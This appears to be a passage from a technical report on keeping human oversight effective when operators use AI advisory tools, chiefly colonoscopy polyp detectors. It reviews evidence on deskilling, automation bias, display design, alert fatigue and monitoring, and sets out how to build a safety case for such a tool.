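If getting used to the detector makes doctors search less hard without it, trials that compare doctors' performance with and without it will exaggerate its benefit. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study, tried to measure this using records from four centres that introduced Olympus's Endo-AID detector in late 2021. From then on, the detector switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

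The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. It excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the tool. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of patients in whom they found an adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), with a decline at all four centres. The 95% confidence interval for the overall fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

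On days with the detector on, the rate was 25.3%. The detector seems to add about three percentage points when compared with other days in the same period (22.4%), but doctors using it did about three points worse than doctors did before anyone used it (28.4%). Neither difference is statistically significant. The measured influence therefore depends on whether the doctors in the comparison group are already used to the tool. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this has inflated the gains in many randomised trials. Zhou finds the idea hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the doctors in the comparison group had used AI before.

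The Polish figures have another possible explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. If these patients had fewer adenomas, or if busier doctors hurried, detection would have fallen both with and without AI. Both rates were below the earlier 28.4%. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but had no record of how long doctors spent searching. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advised caution about blaming AI alone.

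The finding also concerns less dangerous growths. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination after the introduction as before it (0.063 and 0.062). This is somewhat reassuring, but advanced adenomas are too rare for a study of this size to rule out a moderate drop.

A larger Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with GI Genius, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

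| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| All 13 | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

The inexperienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, had clearly higher detection rates with the tool. After its removal they still seemed to do better than at the start, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Three doctors who had started with below-average detection rates did few of the later examinations, which raised the group's average. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may be less willing to use such a tool, or may have less to gain. In the Danish trial, however, it was the experienced doctors who improved significantly,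 so a hospital can't assume that either group will benefit.

### Why the two studies can both be right

The Polish and Norwegian researchers measured different things, even though Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both studies.

| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Existing records | Planned trial, with phases in a fixed order |
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
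| Unaided examinations | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| AI during the "after" period | Still in use on other days | Removed |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm, by the doctor's estimate |
| Main weakness | Patients and workload changed | Doctors gained experience over many months |

The Polish doctors were still using the detector on other days. They may still have been able to search well without it, but searched less carefully because they had got used to its help. The Norwegian doctors had lost the tool altogether and had time to readjust. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may fade once the tool is gone.

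That would fit both results, but the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. Experienced doctors started at 28.3%, and the confidence interval for their later result runs from about 23% to about 31%. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely, but a somewhat smaller one is possible.

The result for inexperienced doctors is even less certain. Their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and that much practice should have made them better. If the tool had slowed their learning, the two effects might have cancelled out. Three doctors did at most 25 examinations each in the last phase, too few to show whether their own detection had changed.

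Neither study had a group of doctors who never used AI during the same months, so it is unclear how much detection changes for other reasons, such as practice, workload or a different mix of patients. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work both with and without AI, in random order. Until someone runs one, a maker should treat a temporary drop in unaided detection as a real possibility. A drop would matter most when the detector breaks down, because the safety argument assumes that the doctor can then work as well as before.

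### Where doctors look

Eye-tracking could show how a detector affects the search itself. Both research teams cite an experiment that tracked endoscopists' gaze as they watched colonoscopy videos. The endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance with a detector than without one. Budzyń and colleagues see this as a sign of over-dependence, since doctors who wait for a marker have less reason to scan the picture.

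*Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* (Ishibashi, Okusa and colleagues, 2025) makes that interpretation less certain. The researchers recorded the gaze of five expert endoscopists every 30 milliseconds during 158 colonoscopies, without testing a detector. The doctors' eyes moved less in examinations where they found an adenoma, averaging 29.9 pixels between recordings compared with 33.3 in the others. The researchers excluded the time doctors spent observing and treating polyps, so the difference doesn't simply come from staring at a polyp they had found.

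Shorter eye movements may therefore mean a careful search or a lazy one. Where the doctor looks is probably more informative. Ishibashi and colleagues divided the screen into six rows and found that doctors spent 13.7% of the time looking at the bottom row in examinations with an adenoma, and 9.6% in those without. In an earlier randomised trial, the same group had steered doctors' gaze towards the edges of the screen and the doctors found more adenomas, which makes it more likely that looking at the edges helps doctors find them.

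To test whether the squares pull attention away from the rest of the picture, researchers could measure how long doctors look at its edges with the squares shown and hidden. If doctors look there less when the squares are shown, that would be a warning sign even if they missed no polyps during the test. Missed polyps are so rare that a test may include none, while gaze data accumulate every second.

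### When the advice is wrong

In ordinary trials, the assistant is mostly right, so its errors have little effect on the average result. Experiments in other fields, several of which Sánchez reviews, isolate the effect of errors by including cases in which the advice is wrong.

In one study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still misrated more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong.

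These figures overstate the harm from wrong advice. They compare good advice with bad advice, so the gap also includes whatever the good advice added. To measure the advice's influence, the researchers would have needed ratings of the same images with no suggestion. The readers also knew that no patient would suffer from a mistake. The error rate of 12 in 40 is also far higher than that of systems hospitals use.

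One eye-tracking experiment included a condition without advice, so it could measure the effect of a missing prompt. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. This drop of 32 percentage points consisted entirely of errors of omission. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it is the most direct evidence in this report that people take the absence of a prompt to mean that nothing is wrong.

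Training may not be enough to prevent such errors. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others, even though they could choose whether to consult the model. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect.

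In another experiment, doctors received the same wrong advice from either an AI system or a supposed human expert, and their accuracy fell to a similar extent. This suggests that people defer to advice in general, not just to AI, when they are unsure.

Good advice can also have too little influence. In a trial with 50 doctors, those with access to GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, scored 76% on difficult written cases. Doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access evidently rejected or never obtained much of its good advice, although the trial did not test why.

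Sánchez suggests that advice helps most when people can check it easily. A doctor can check a polyp detector's green square by looking at the spot it marks, whereas checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. This plausibly explains why detectors have done better in trials than diagnostic chatbots, but nobody has tested it directly. It also implies that the absence of an alert is the hardest advice to check, even from a polyp detector, because the doctor would have to search the whole picture again.

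### The competence shadow

In some jobs, the assistant's first answer also affects what people think to look for. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) analyses this effect for safety engineers, who list the ways a machine could cause harm. Suppose an AI drafts this list for a robot that helps elderly people at home. The draft covers collisions and mechanical failures but leaves out hazards specific to people with dementia. An engineer who starts from the draft may check every line carefully and never think of the missing hazards. Siddique calls this narrowing of what the engineer considers the *competence shadow*.

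The analysis describes four causes and gives each a factor between 0 and 1, which is the share of the engineer's independent ability that remains:

- *Framing.* The draft defines what counts as a hazard, and other kinds become harder to think of (0.8).
- *Attention.* The engineer spends most of the time checking what the AI found, which leaves less time to look for what it missed (0.3).
- *Confidence.* The engineer drops some findings because the AI did not have them (0.7).
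- *Time.* Managers see how fast the AI works and shorten the schedule (0.6).

If the causes act independently, the factors multiply. The engineer keeps a share s = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10. Let q_AI be the share of hazards that the AI finds and q_h the share that the engineer would find alone. Together they find

Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) · s · q_h

The first term is the share of hazards the AI finds, and the second is the share the engineer adds from those the AI missed. With q_AI = 0.65, q_h = 0.85 and s = 0.10, the result is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85, or about 0.68. The engineer would have found 85% of the hazards alone but finds only 68% with the AI's help. Without any shadow (s = 1), the two together would find about 95%.

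Siddique states that these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the four factors in safety engineering. The result depends heavily on the attention factor of 0.3, which alone lowers the total from 89% to 72%. It also assumes that the engineer keeps every correct item in the AI's draft.

The formula is more useful for finding when consulting the AI does more harm than good. With the same values for q_AI and q_h, the engineer and the AI together do worse than the engineer alone if s falls below about 0.67. If s really were 0.10, the AI would have to find about 84% of the hazards by itself to make up for the loss. (Siddique gives 74%, which doesn't match the paper's own formula.) But in the same model, an engineer who lists hazards before consulting the AI does better than one working alone.

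A polyp detector makes doctors less likely to overlook unmarked lesions than a finished list would, if it has this effect at all, because they still search the live picture themselves. The effect is most likely with sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancer. Spadaccini and colleagues say that detectors may have been trained on too few of these lesions. A doctor who relied on the markers could therefore miss more of them. The pooled trials show no sign of this. The analysis of 44 trials found that doctors detected these lesions in somewhat more patients when they used a detector, and the analysis of 28 trials found no significant difference.

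Unlike the four separate factors, the overall share s is fairly easy to measure. Researchers need to know how often people find the cases that the assistant misses, both with and without its help. In the breast-screening experiment, readers found 39% of the cancers that the AI missed when they used it and 71% of them when they worked alone, so s was about 0.55. If readers working alone found 71% of all cancers, the formula implies that an AI would have to detect about 52% by itself before it did more good than harm. The experiment had only ten readers, which is too few to rely on that number. But a maker of polyp detectors could run the same test by switching off the markers for some of the polyps in recorded videos, without telling the doctors, and counting how many of those polyps they still find.

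## Presenting advice so that the operator still judges independently

An operator can catch an assistant's mistakes only by judging independently of it. Suppose a detector misses 10% of polyps and a doctor misses 20%. If the misses are unrelated, only 2% of polyps escape both, but if the doctor looks only where the detector puts a marker, at least 10% escape. Real misses overlap somewhat, because a flat, pale polyp is hard for both to spot. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, similarly argues that arbitration in double reading can correct an AI error only if the human readers do not share it. Designers can protect this independence in several ways, but most take time or waste some good advice.

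### Judging first, seeing the advice second

The most direct protection against anchoring is to withhold the advice until the operator has made a judgement. In an early test, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's output with each X-ray, while the other had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the output.

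The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their provisional diagnoses and found the AI less useful. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so ignoring it made them less accurate than they could have been. But the group that saw the AI's advice immediately gained only a little, because they also accepted wrong advice. Answering first did not take longer, which surprised the researchers.

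A newer trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), found a similar trade-off. The researchers gave 70 US doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 85% when the AI answered first, 82% when they answered first, and 75% with conventional resources. The three-point difference could easily be due to chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among doctors who answered first, the score on those decisions rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

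The trial also found that doctors influenced the model. When the doctor went first, the model received the doctor's answer along with the case. In 48% of the sampled cases, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the model went first. An output-only assistant could have the same problem if the operator types a first judgement on the screen it captures, so the operator should record it outside the captured area.

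### Where the advice appears

Showing advice on a separate monitor or a switchable overlay lets the operator study the unmarked picture first. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to form their own impression and then switch a heatmap on and off over the original image. They also warned against crowded screens.

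The drawback is that the operator has to look away or remember to switch the advice on. In an older US pilot study, *Clinical evaluation of a real-time artificial intelligence-based polyp detection system*, the markers appeared on a second monitor beside the main one. Doctors usually watched the main monitor while inserting the endoscope and removing polyps, because the marked video might lag.

Marks on the image itself do not necessarily make people search less. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected lesions and again, at least two weeks later, without them. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the readers' eyes reached it 1.3 seconds sooner than without the box. They then spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and covered 10.5 percentage points more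 of the lung area.

On 12 images where the boxes missed the only lesion, one radiologist's accuracy fell from 66.7% without boxes to 16.7% with them. The other two did slightly better with boxes. The radiologist whose accuracy fell was also the fastest, at about five seconds per image. Three readers are too few for general conclusions, but the result is a good reason for makers to report each reader separately, because an average could hide one person who relies almost entirely on the boxes.

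Overlays can also create extra work. In *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, radiologists seemed to double-check both positive and negative suggestions. This took time, but a safety argument depends on such checks.

### Showing the reading and the confidence

An assistant that reads numbers off a screen can display them beside its advice, ideally with a small crop of the original image. If it recommends a drug because it misread a blood pressure of 90 as 60, a nurse can quickly spot the mistake. Showing the capture time also helps reveal an outdated image. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, likewise recommends tying explanations to evidence that a person can check.

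This takes up screen space, and operators may stop checking a line that is nearly always right. It also can't expose a failed sensor if the number on the screen is wrong too. It is supported more by reasoning than by experiments.

A stated confidence should help the operator decide when to look harder, but it is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that advice labelled 80% is right about 80% of the time. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on estimating house prices in which a confidence score brought people's trust closer to the model's reliability. But the veterinary radiologists saw a percentage for every finding, and those who saw it from the start still relied too much on wrong advice.

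Operators may also reject good advice. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, human arbitrators dismissed some cancers that the AI had flagged, although it had marked the right place in about half of them. The study suggests showing a confidence value for each marked region, which might help arbitrators decide when to look again.

When its confidence is very low, the assistant can decline to advise. This prevents some bad guesses but leaves the operator without help in what are probably the hardest cases. The operator must also be able to tell whether the assistant has declined or has found nothing. Mao and colleagues describe filters that either suppress or flag unusable video frames. For a polyp detector, flagging is safer, because a suppressed frame looks the same as one without polyps. Like an operating-domain monitor, the flag should respond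 to a few seconds of video rather than to single frames.

### A visible sign that the advice is off

Operators also need to know when the whole tool is off or outside its operating domain. If the blinking ready signal of GI Genius disappears, the doctor has to notice its absence. A message such as "No advice: narrow-band imaging" would be harder to overlook if it stayed on the main monitor for as long as the condition lasted.

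Such a sign has little downside unless it keeps switching on and off and becomes another distraction. Direct experiments on these signs are hard to find, but a maker could run one fairly easily by switching off the detector during a simulated colonoscopy and measuring how long doctors take to notice.

### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help operators decide when to accept advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2021 and 2022 in which explanations made the AI's errors harder for people to detect. Another 2021 study found that explanations helped only when the AI was better than people working alone. In a 2024 study, radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with ones based on typical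 examples, though they were largely unaware that the format had influenced them.

Kraft and colleagues tested two versions of an AI with eight professionals who look for brief disturbances in overnight sleep recordings. One version gave only suggestions, while the other also showed its confidence, its decision threshold and the signals that had influenced it most. When the professionals scored a recording themselves and then used the AI to check their work, the version with explanations produced median results about 30% better than the other. This approach also took longer, and most participants preferred having the AI from the start.

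The gain is encouraging, but it may partly reflect professionals accepting the AI's advice more often. The study measured performance against the same clinical standard that the researchers had used to train the AI, so copying the AI could improve a score. It is also hard to know who was right, because when the professionals worked alone, their agreement was only 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

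Everett and colleagues' trial offers some support for a different kind of explanation. Their system compared the doctor's diagnoses with its own and listed evidence for and against each one. Doctors gained 7 to 10 points, whereas those in the earlier trial, who used ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases, gained almost nothing. This difference suggests that the comparison of diagnoses helped, although the trial didn't test a version without it.

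Heatmaps deserve more suspicion because, as Mao and colleagues warn, they can look persuasive without reflecting how the network reached its answer. A maker should therefore test explanations on cases where the advice is wrong. If doctors accept more wrong advice with an explanation than without it, the explanation is harmful, even if they like it.

### Asking for a reason

Some designs force the operator to think before accepting advice. Fogliato and colleagues describe older experiments in which people had to request advice or wait for a deliberately slow program. These measures reduced reliance on the AI and improved performance, but decisions took longer. *First Impressions* cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

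Requiring a written reason is a stronger version of the same idea. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* describes systems that record an explicit override when a pathologist disagrees with the AI. These records are useful for audits, but if only disagreement requires extra work, accepting the AI's advice becomes easier than rejecting it. Asking for a short reason in both cases avoids this.

An endoscopist can't justify a response to every green square, since most disappear within half a second. Stating a reason before removing tissue is more practical. A reason such as "flat, four millimetres, irregular surface" requires looking at the growth and not just the square. This could prevent unnecessary removals, but it wouldn't help find polyps that the detector misses.

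### Limiting the alert rate

Too many false alarms can make operators ignore the real ones. Chung, Lee and colleagues studied this in 3,047 patients in Seoul (*A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems*, 2024). Both systems had found every polyp in standalone tests, but system A put false markers on 3.2% of frames and system B on 0.6%.

| | No detector | System A | System B |
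|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an adenoma found | 44.3% | 43.4% | 50.4% |
| Rate of removing harmless tissue | 23.8% | 29.2% | 21.3% |

Only the detector with fewer false alarms helped. The products may differ in other ways, so false alarms may not explain the whole gap, but the same group of endoscopists used both.

A more recent study, *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the effect can build up over a day. It analysed 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal. With a detector, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of patients during their first three procedures of the day and in 39.9% after that. Without one, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. Ordinary tiredness should have affected both groups, so alert fatigue is a plausible explanation, though this conference abstract doesn't test it directly.

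Chung and colleagues suggest a limit of fewer than ten false alarms per colonoscopy, counting even brief ones. Current detectors can far exceed that. *Beyond White-Light Colonoscopy* cites a study with an average of 27.3, more than half of them caused by folds in the bowel wall. Version 4 of GI Genius marked about 107 false objects per patient in its standalone test, most of them briefly.

Reducing false alerts usually means losing some correct ones. In *A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer‐aided detection (CADe) software*, the most sensitive detectors also produced the most false alerts. A maker should meet a limit on alerts by making the detector more selective throughout the examination. A fixed quota would be dangerous, because a detector that stopped after its tenth alert could fail to flag a real polyp.

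### When seconds count

An operator who judges first needs time to decide, read the advice and reconsider. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study spent more than ten minutes on each case. A pilot with ten seconds to respond doesn't have time for all three steps, and the advice is useless if it arrives after the pilot has acted.

In colonoscopy, a detector could delay each marker by a second or two to give the doctor a chance to see the polyp first, but some polyps would leave the view before the marker appeared. It could also save pictures of suspicious spots and show them before the doctor moves on to the next stretch of bowel. The doctor could then go back, which would lengthen the examination.

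Where there is no time for either, most of the preparation has to happen beforehand. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) models a software copilot for small urban aircraft that has direct access to three position sensors. If tall buildings disturb the GPS, the software detects that the sensors disagree, warns the pilot and waits for the pilot to accept or reject the warning. The researchers proved that, in their model, the aircraft keeps using the GPS if the pilot rejects the warning. They left cases where the pilot answers late or not at all for future work, although these matter most when time is short.

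Designers can limit the advice to a few alerts that the operator can check at a glance. Crews can rehearse their response to each alert in a simulator, including cases where the alert is false. The design also needs a safe default in case nobody responds to an alert.

Operators may still be unable to judge the assistant's advice independently. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so. If an operator has no time to check the advice, the safety case should not count that person as an independent check. It has to rely on the assistant's tested accuracy and the watched system's own protections.

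### Logging the frame, the advice and the decision

Hospitals can look for problems over weeks or months if they log each case. The log should include the captured frame, the software version, the advice and the operator's decision, with the time of each. Reviewers need the frame to tell whether the assistant misread a good picture or received a bad one. Storing frames creates privacy risks, since they may contain patients' names.

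The operator's first judgement belongs in the log too. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes when the first judgement and the advice conflict and one of them is right:

| First judgement | Advice | Operator keeps the first judgement | Operator switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

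If the operator and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the operator relied on the advice, so tracking agreement alone is a limited form of monitoring. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a study that measured agreement between readers and AI in ten sessions over three months. Each reader read 18 chest X-rays per session, which was calculated to be enough to detect a moderate trend. But rising agreement could mean either that readers were deferring more or that they were getting better at the task.

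In colonoscopy, the AI's marker often appears before the doctor has seen the polyp, so there is no first judgement to log. The hospital has to hide the advice in some cases to find out what doctors do without it.

### Hiding the advice on a random sample

The cases in which advice is hidden should be chosen at random. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could instead choose whether to use the AI viewer after seeing whether the AI had tagged an examination as normal. Some used the viewer for examinations tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest. The examinations read with and without the viewer were therefore not comparable, and the researchers had to change their analysis.

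During a hidden-advice case, the assistant keeps running and logs the advice it would have given. Hiding advice only for low-risk patients reduces the harm this could cause, but the results then apply only to such patients.

Suppose a hospital hides the markers in one of every 20 colonoscopies. It wants to detect a difference as large as the average gain in the pooled trials, from 36.7% to 44.7%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of hidden cases is roughly

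n = 7.85 × [p_h(1 − p_h) + p_s(1 − p_s)/k] / (p_s − p_h)²

Here p_h is the detection rate with the advice hidden, p_s is the rate with it shown, and k is the number of shown cases for each hidden one. The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. With k = 19, this gives

n = 7.85 × [0.232 + 0.247/19] / 0.08² ≈ 300

The hospital needs about 300 hidden cases and 5,700 shown ones. At 3,000 colonoscopies a year, that takes two years. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 1,200 hidden cases, or eight years, so hospitals would have to pool their data.

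A hospital may also want to know whether unaided detection is getting worse. To detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, as in the Polish study, it would need about 820 hidden cases in each of the two periods it compares. Collecting that many cases takes too long to give an early warning. Tests on recorded videos, with some correct markers removed, can produce results much sooner.

Recorded videos are also the only safe way to measure how much doctors rely on the absence of markers. Doctors who don't know that the markers are hidden may rely on their absence, which is an unacceptable risk with a real patient. Live checks should therefore display the "off" sign, although doctors who see it may search harder than usual. These checks should measure how well doctors work when they know they are working without the markers.

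Even a well-run check can be misleading. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out that people adapt to a tool, and that only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with this. They define the *skilling effect* as the unaided results of people who have been using the tool minus those of people who never had it, so a negative value suggests deskilling.

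Occasionally hiding the tool's advice can't measure that effect, because everyone in the comparison already uses the tool. In the Polish study, this method would have shown the detector's apparent gain of about 3 percentage points but not the earlier fall in unaided detection.

Wang and Baiocchi propose separating these effects with a trial in which some doctors always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered times. A trial with five periods needs at least ten doctors, and preferably many more. A manufacturer or a group of hospitals could realistically run one, but a single endoscopy unit would struggle to.

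### Practice without the tool

Regular unaided work could help doctors keep the skills they need when the detector fails. Cases in which the detector's advice is hidden provide some of this practice, and recorded colonoscopies with known polyps can add feedback without risk to patients. Simulator sessions can also include a detector that fails halfway through.

Making people judge first while they use the tool may not be an adequate substitute. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which 552 US adults practised checking health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first, and others saw the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 participants judged new claims without the AI. Those who had seen the evidence first did no better than the others, and their estimated performance was slightly worse. The participants were not trained professionals and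 had practised on only ten claims with an AI that was always right, so endoscopists may respond differently.

It is unclear how much unaided practice doctors need. A hospital could start with a fixed number of sessions a year and add more if detection falls in the cases where it hides the assistant's advice.

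## Building the safety case and meeting the rules

A safety case has to combine bench tests, detection trials and checks on the operator's skill into one argument that an outsider can examine. Regulators ask for much, but not all, of the same evidence, and they divide it up differently.

### A claim tree for a polyp detector

The top claim might be that colonoscopy with one version of a detector, on a stated list of processors and settings, is acceptably safe for the intended patients. Three claims support it.

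| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubts that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector does not disturb the endoscope or the doctor's view | Tests of delay, pixels and electrical interference; bypass tests with the power cut | The bypass needs power; background programs slow the box; an update opens a new way in |
| Its advice is good enough for finding polyps | Standalone tests on each processor; retests after changes; tests with a frozen feed | The reference answers leave out polyps that doctors missed; the hospital uses an untested picture setting |
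| Doctors decide at least as well with it as without it | Randomised trials; recorded videos with some correct markers removed; logs of unaided detection | Doctors search unmarked areas less carefully; their skills fade; they behave differently in trials |

Cosmo's public summaries for GI Genius describe many of the tests in the middle column, but they don't describe a power-cut test of the bypass or a trial with markers removed.

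The top claim depends on all three supporting claims, so doubts about them add up. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 15%. That limit holds even if the claims are not independent.

### Why "the human decides" cannot carry the case

When a doctor always makes the decision, the chance of harm is the chance that the advice is wrong multiplied by the chance that the doctor fails to catch the error. A maker who wants to shorten the tree by arguing that the doctor makes bad advice harmless has to measure the second probability with people using the tool.

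In the small breast-screening experiment described earlier, readers missed 29% of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked alone, and 61% when they used the AI. If an AI missed 10% of all cancers, a safety case based on the readers' unaided skill would predict that the AI and the readers would both miss 2.9% of cancers, but the real figure would be 6.1%.

The operator is an even weaker safeguard if the display is wrong. When the tank sensor in the earlier example fails, the assistant and the operator see the same false level. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault makes two supposedly separate safeguards fail together. The operator can catch the error only with information from another source, such as a second gauge or a call to a colleague beside the tank.

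Tan (2026) points out in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that a person's recorded acceptance gives a result authority without showing that it is correct. A safety case therefore can't rely only on a log showing that the operator approved every decision.

### When a simple checker helps

An independent checker is a small program that compares advice with fixed rules and blocks or flags anything outside them. Bloomfield and Rushby call such programs guards. In one of their examples, an unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect when an AI is about to steer it out, and ordinary guidance software can take over, so nobody has to prove that the AI flies well.

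This works because the guard gets the aircraft's position without the AI's help. Bloomfield and Rushby write that checking an action against a faulty model of the world does no good. Suppose an assistant misreads a baby's weight of 7.2 kg as 72 kg and suggests an adult dose. A checker that uses the misread weight will approve the dose, but one that uses only the ward's maximum dose will block it. The second checker would still let through smaller errors that stay under the maximum, so it limits the harm from bad advice without making the advice right.

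In polyp detection, a simple checking program can catch a frozen picture or the wrong type of light, but not a missed polyp. If it could reliably find missed polyps, the neural network would be unnecessary.

In a process plant, the existing protection may be enough. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, consider a plant whose safety function is independent of its control system. If an AI added to the controls behaves badly, the safety function intervenes, so some production is lost but an accident is prevented. The main addition to the safety case is then evidence that the AI and its monitor cannot affect the safety function. This argument is attractive because the maker can use a capable model without having to prove it safe.

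However, Winther and Fredriksen leave human-AI interaction out of their analysis, and an output-only assistant affects the plant only through a human. If it wrongly advises that a shutdown sensor is faulty and the operator disables the shutdown, the plant loses that protection even though no cable connects the assistant to the shutdown system. The safety case therefore also has to show that an operator can't switch off the protection on the assistant's advice alone. Requiring a second person's approval would be one way to prevent this.

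A second AI model is a weaker check on the first than its error rate suggests. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 uses and their failures are unrelated, they fail together once in 100 million uses. But if one in ten of the first system's failures comes from an input that also makes the second fail, they fail together once in 100,000 uses. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to prove that failures are unrelated, since some situations are hard for any system to interpret. They still consider a second system useful as one layer among several. Nuclear plants, for example, have a control system, a second system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a strongly assured shutdown system behind both.

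### Assurance 2.0 and its written doubts

The doubts in the right-hand column of the table are central to Assurance 2.0, the method Bloomfield and Rushby prefer for building a case. Each doubt is a *defeater*, a specific reason why a claim may be false or its evidence too weak. Whoever writes the case must record each defeater and then answer it with evidence, narrow the claim, or openly accept the remaining risk.

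The claim that GI Genius works with the Pentax EPK-i7000 rests on 12 polyps from only five patients. That small sample is a defeater, a reason to doubt the claim. Cosmo could answer it with new recordings or take the processor off the compatibility list. The processor stayed on the list, so under Assurance 2.0 someone would have had to explain why such limited evidence was acceptable.

A long list of answered doubts is still worth little if nobody understands it. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, worries that safety cases are becoming an exercise in producing documents, and that AI tools which write them will make this worse. People often believe they understand a system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. He proposes two additions:

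- An *Understanding Basis* sets out why the people involved understand enough to make the decision.
- In a *Personal Understanding Statement*, each of them explains their own grasp of the system so that others can challenge it.

For a polyp detector, the head of an endoscopy unit might have to explain what an unmarked screen means and what the monitor shows if the detector loses power. These questions are sensible and take little time. But Bloomfield describes the method as work in progress, so there is no evidence yet that it improves decisions.

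### Overarching properties

Intent, correctness and innocuity, the three parts of verification introduced at the start, come from a scheme called the *overarching properties*. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA are considering it as a basis for approving software that existing standards don't fit. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies it to neural networks. Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE wrote the report for the FAA, which published it in July with a notice that it is not FAA policy.

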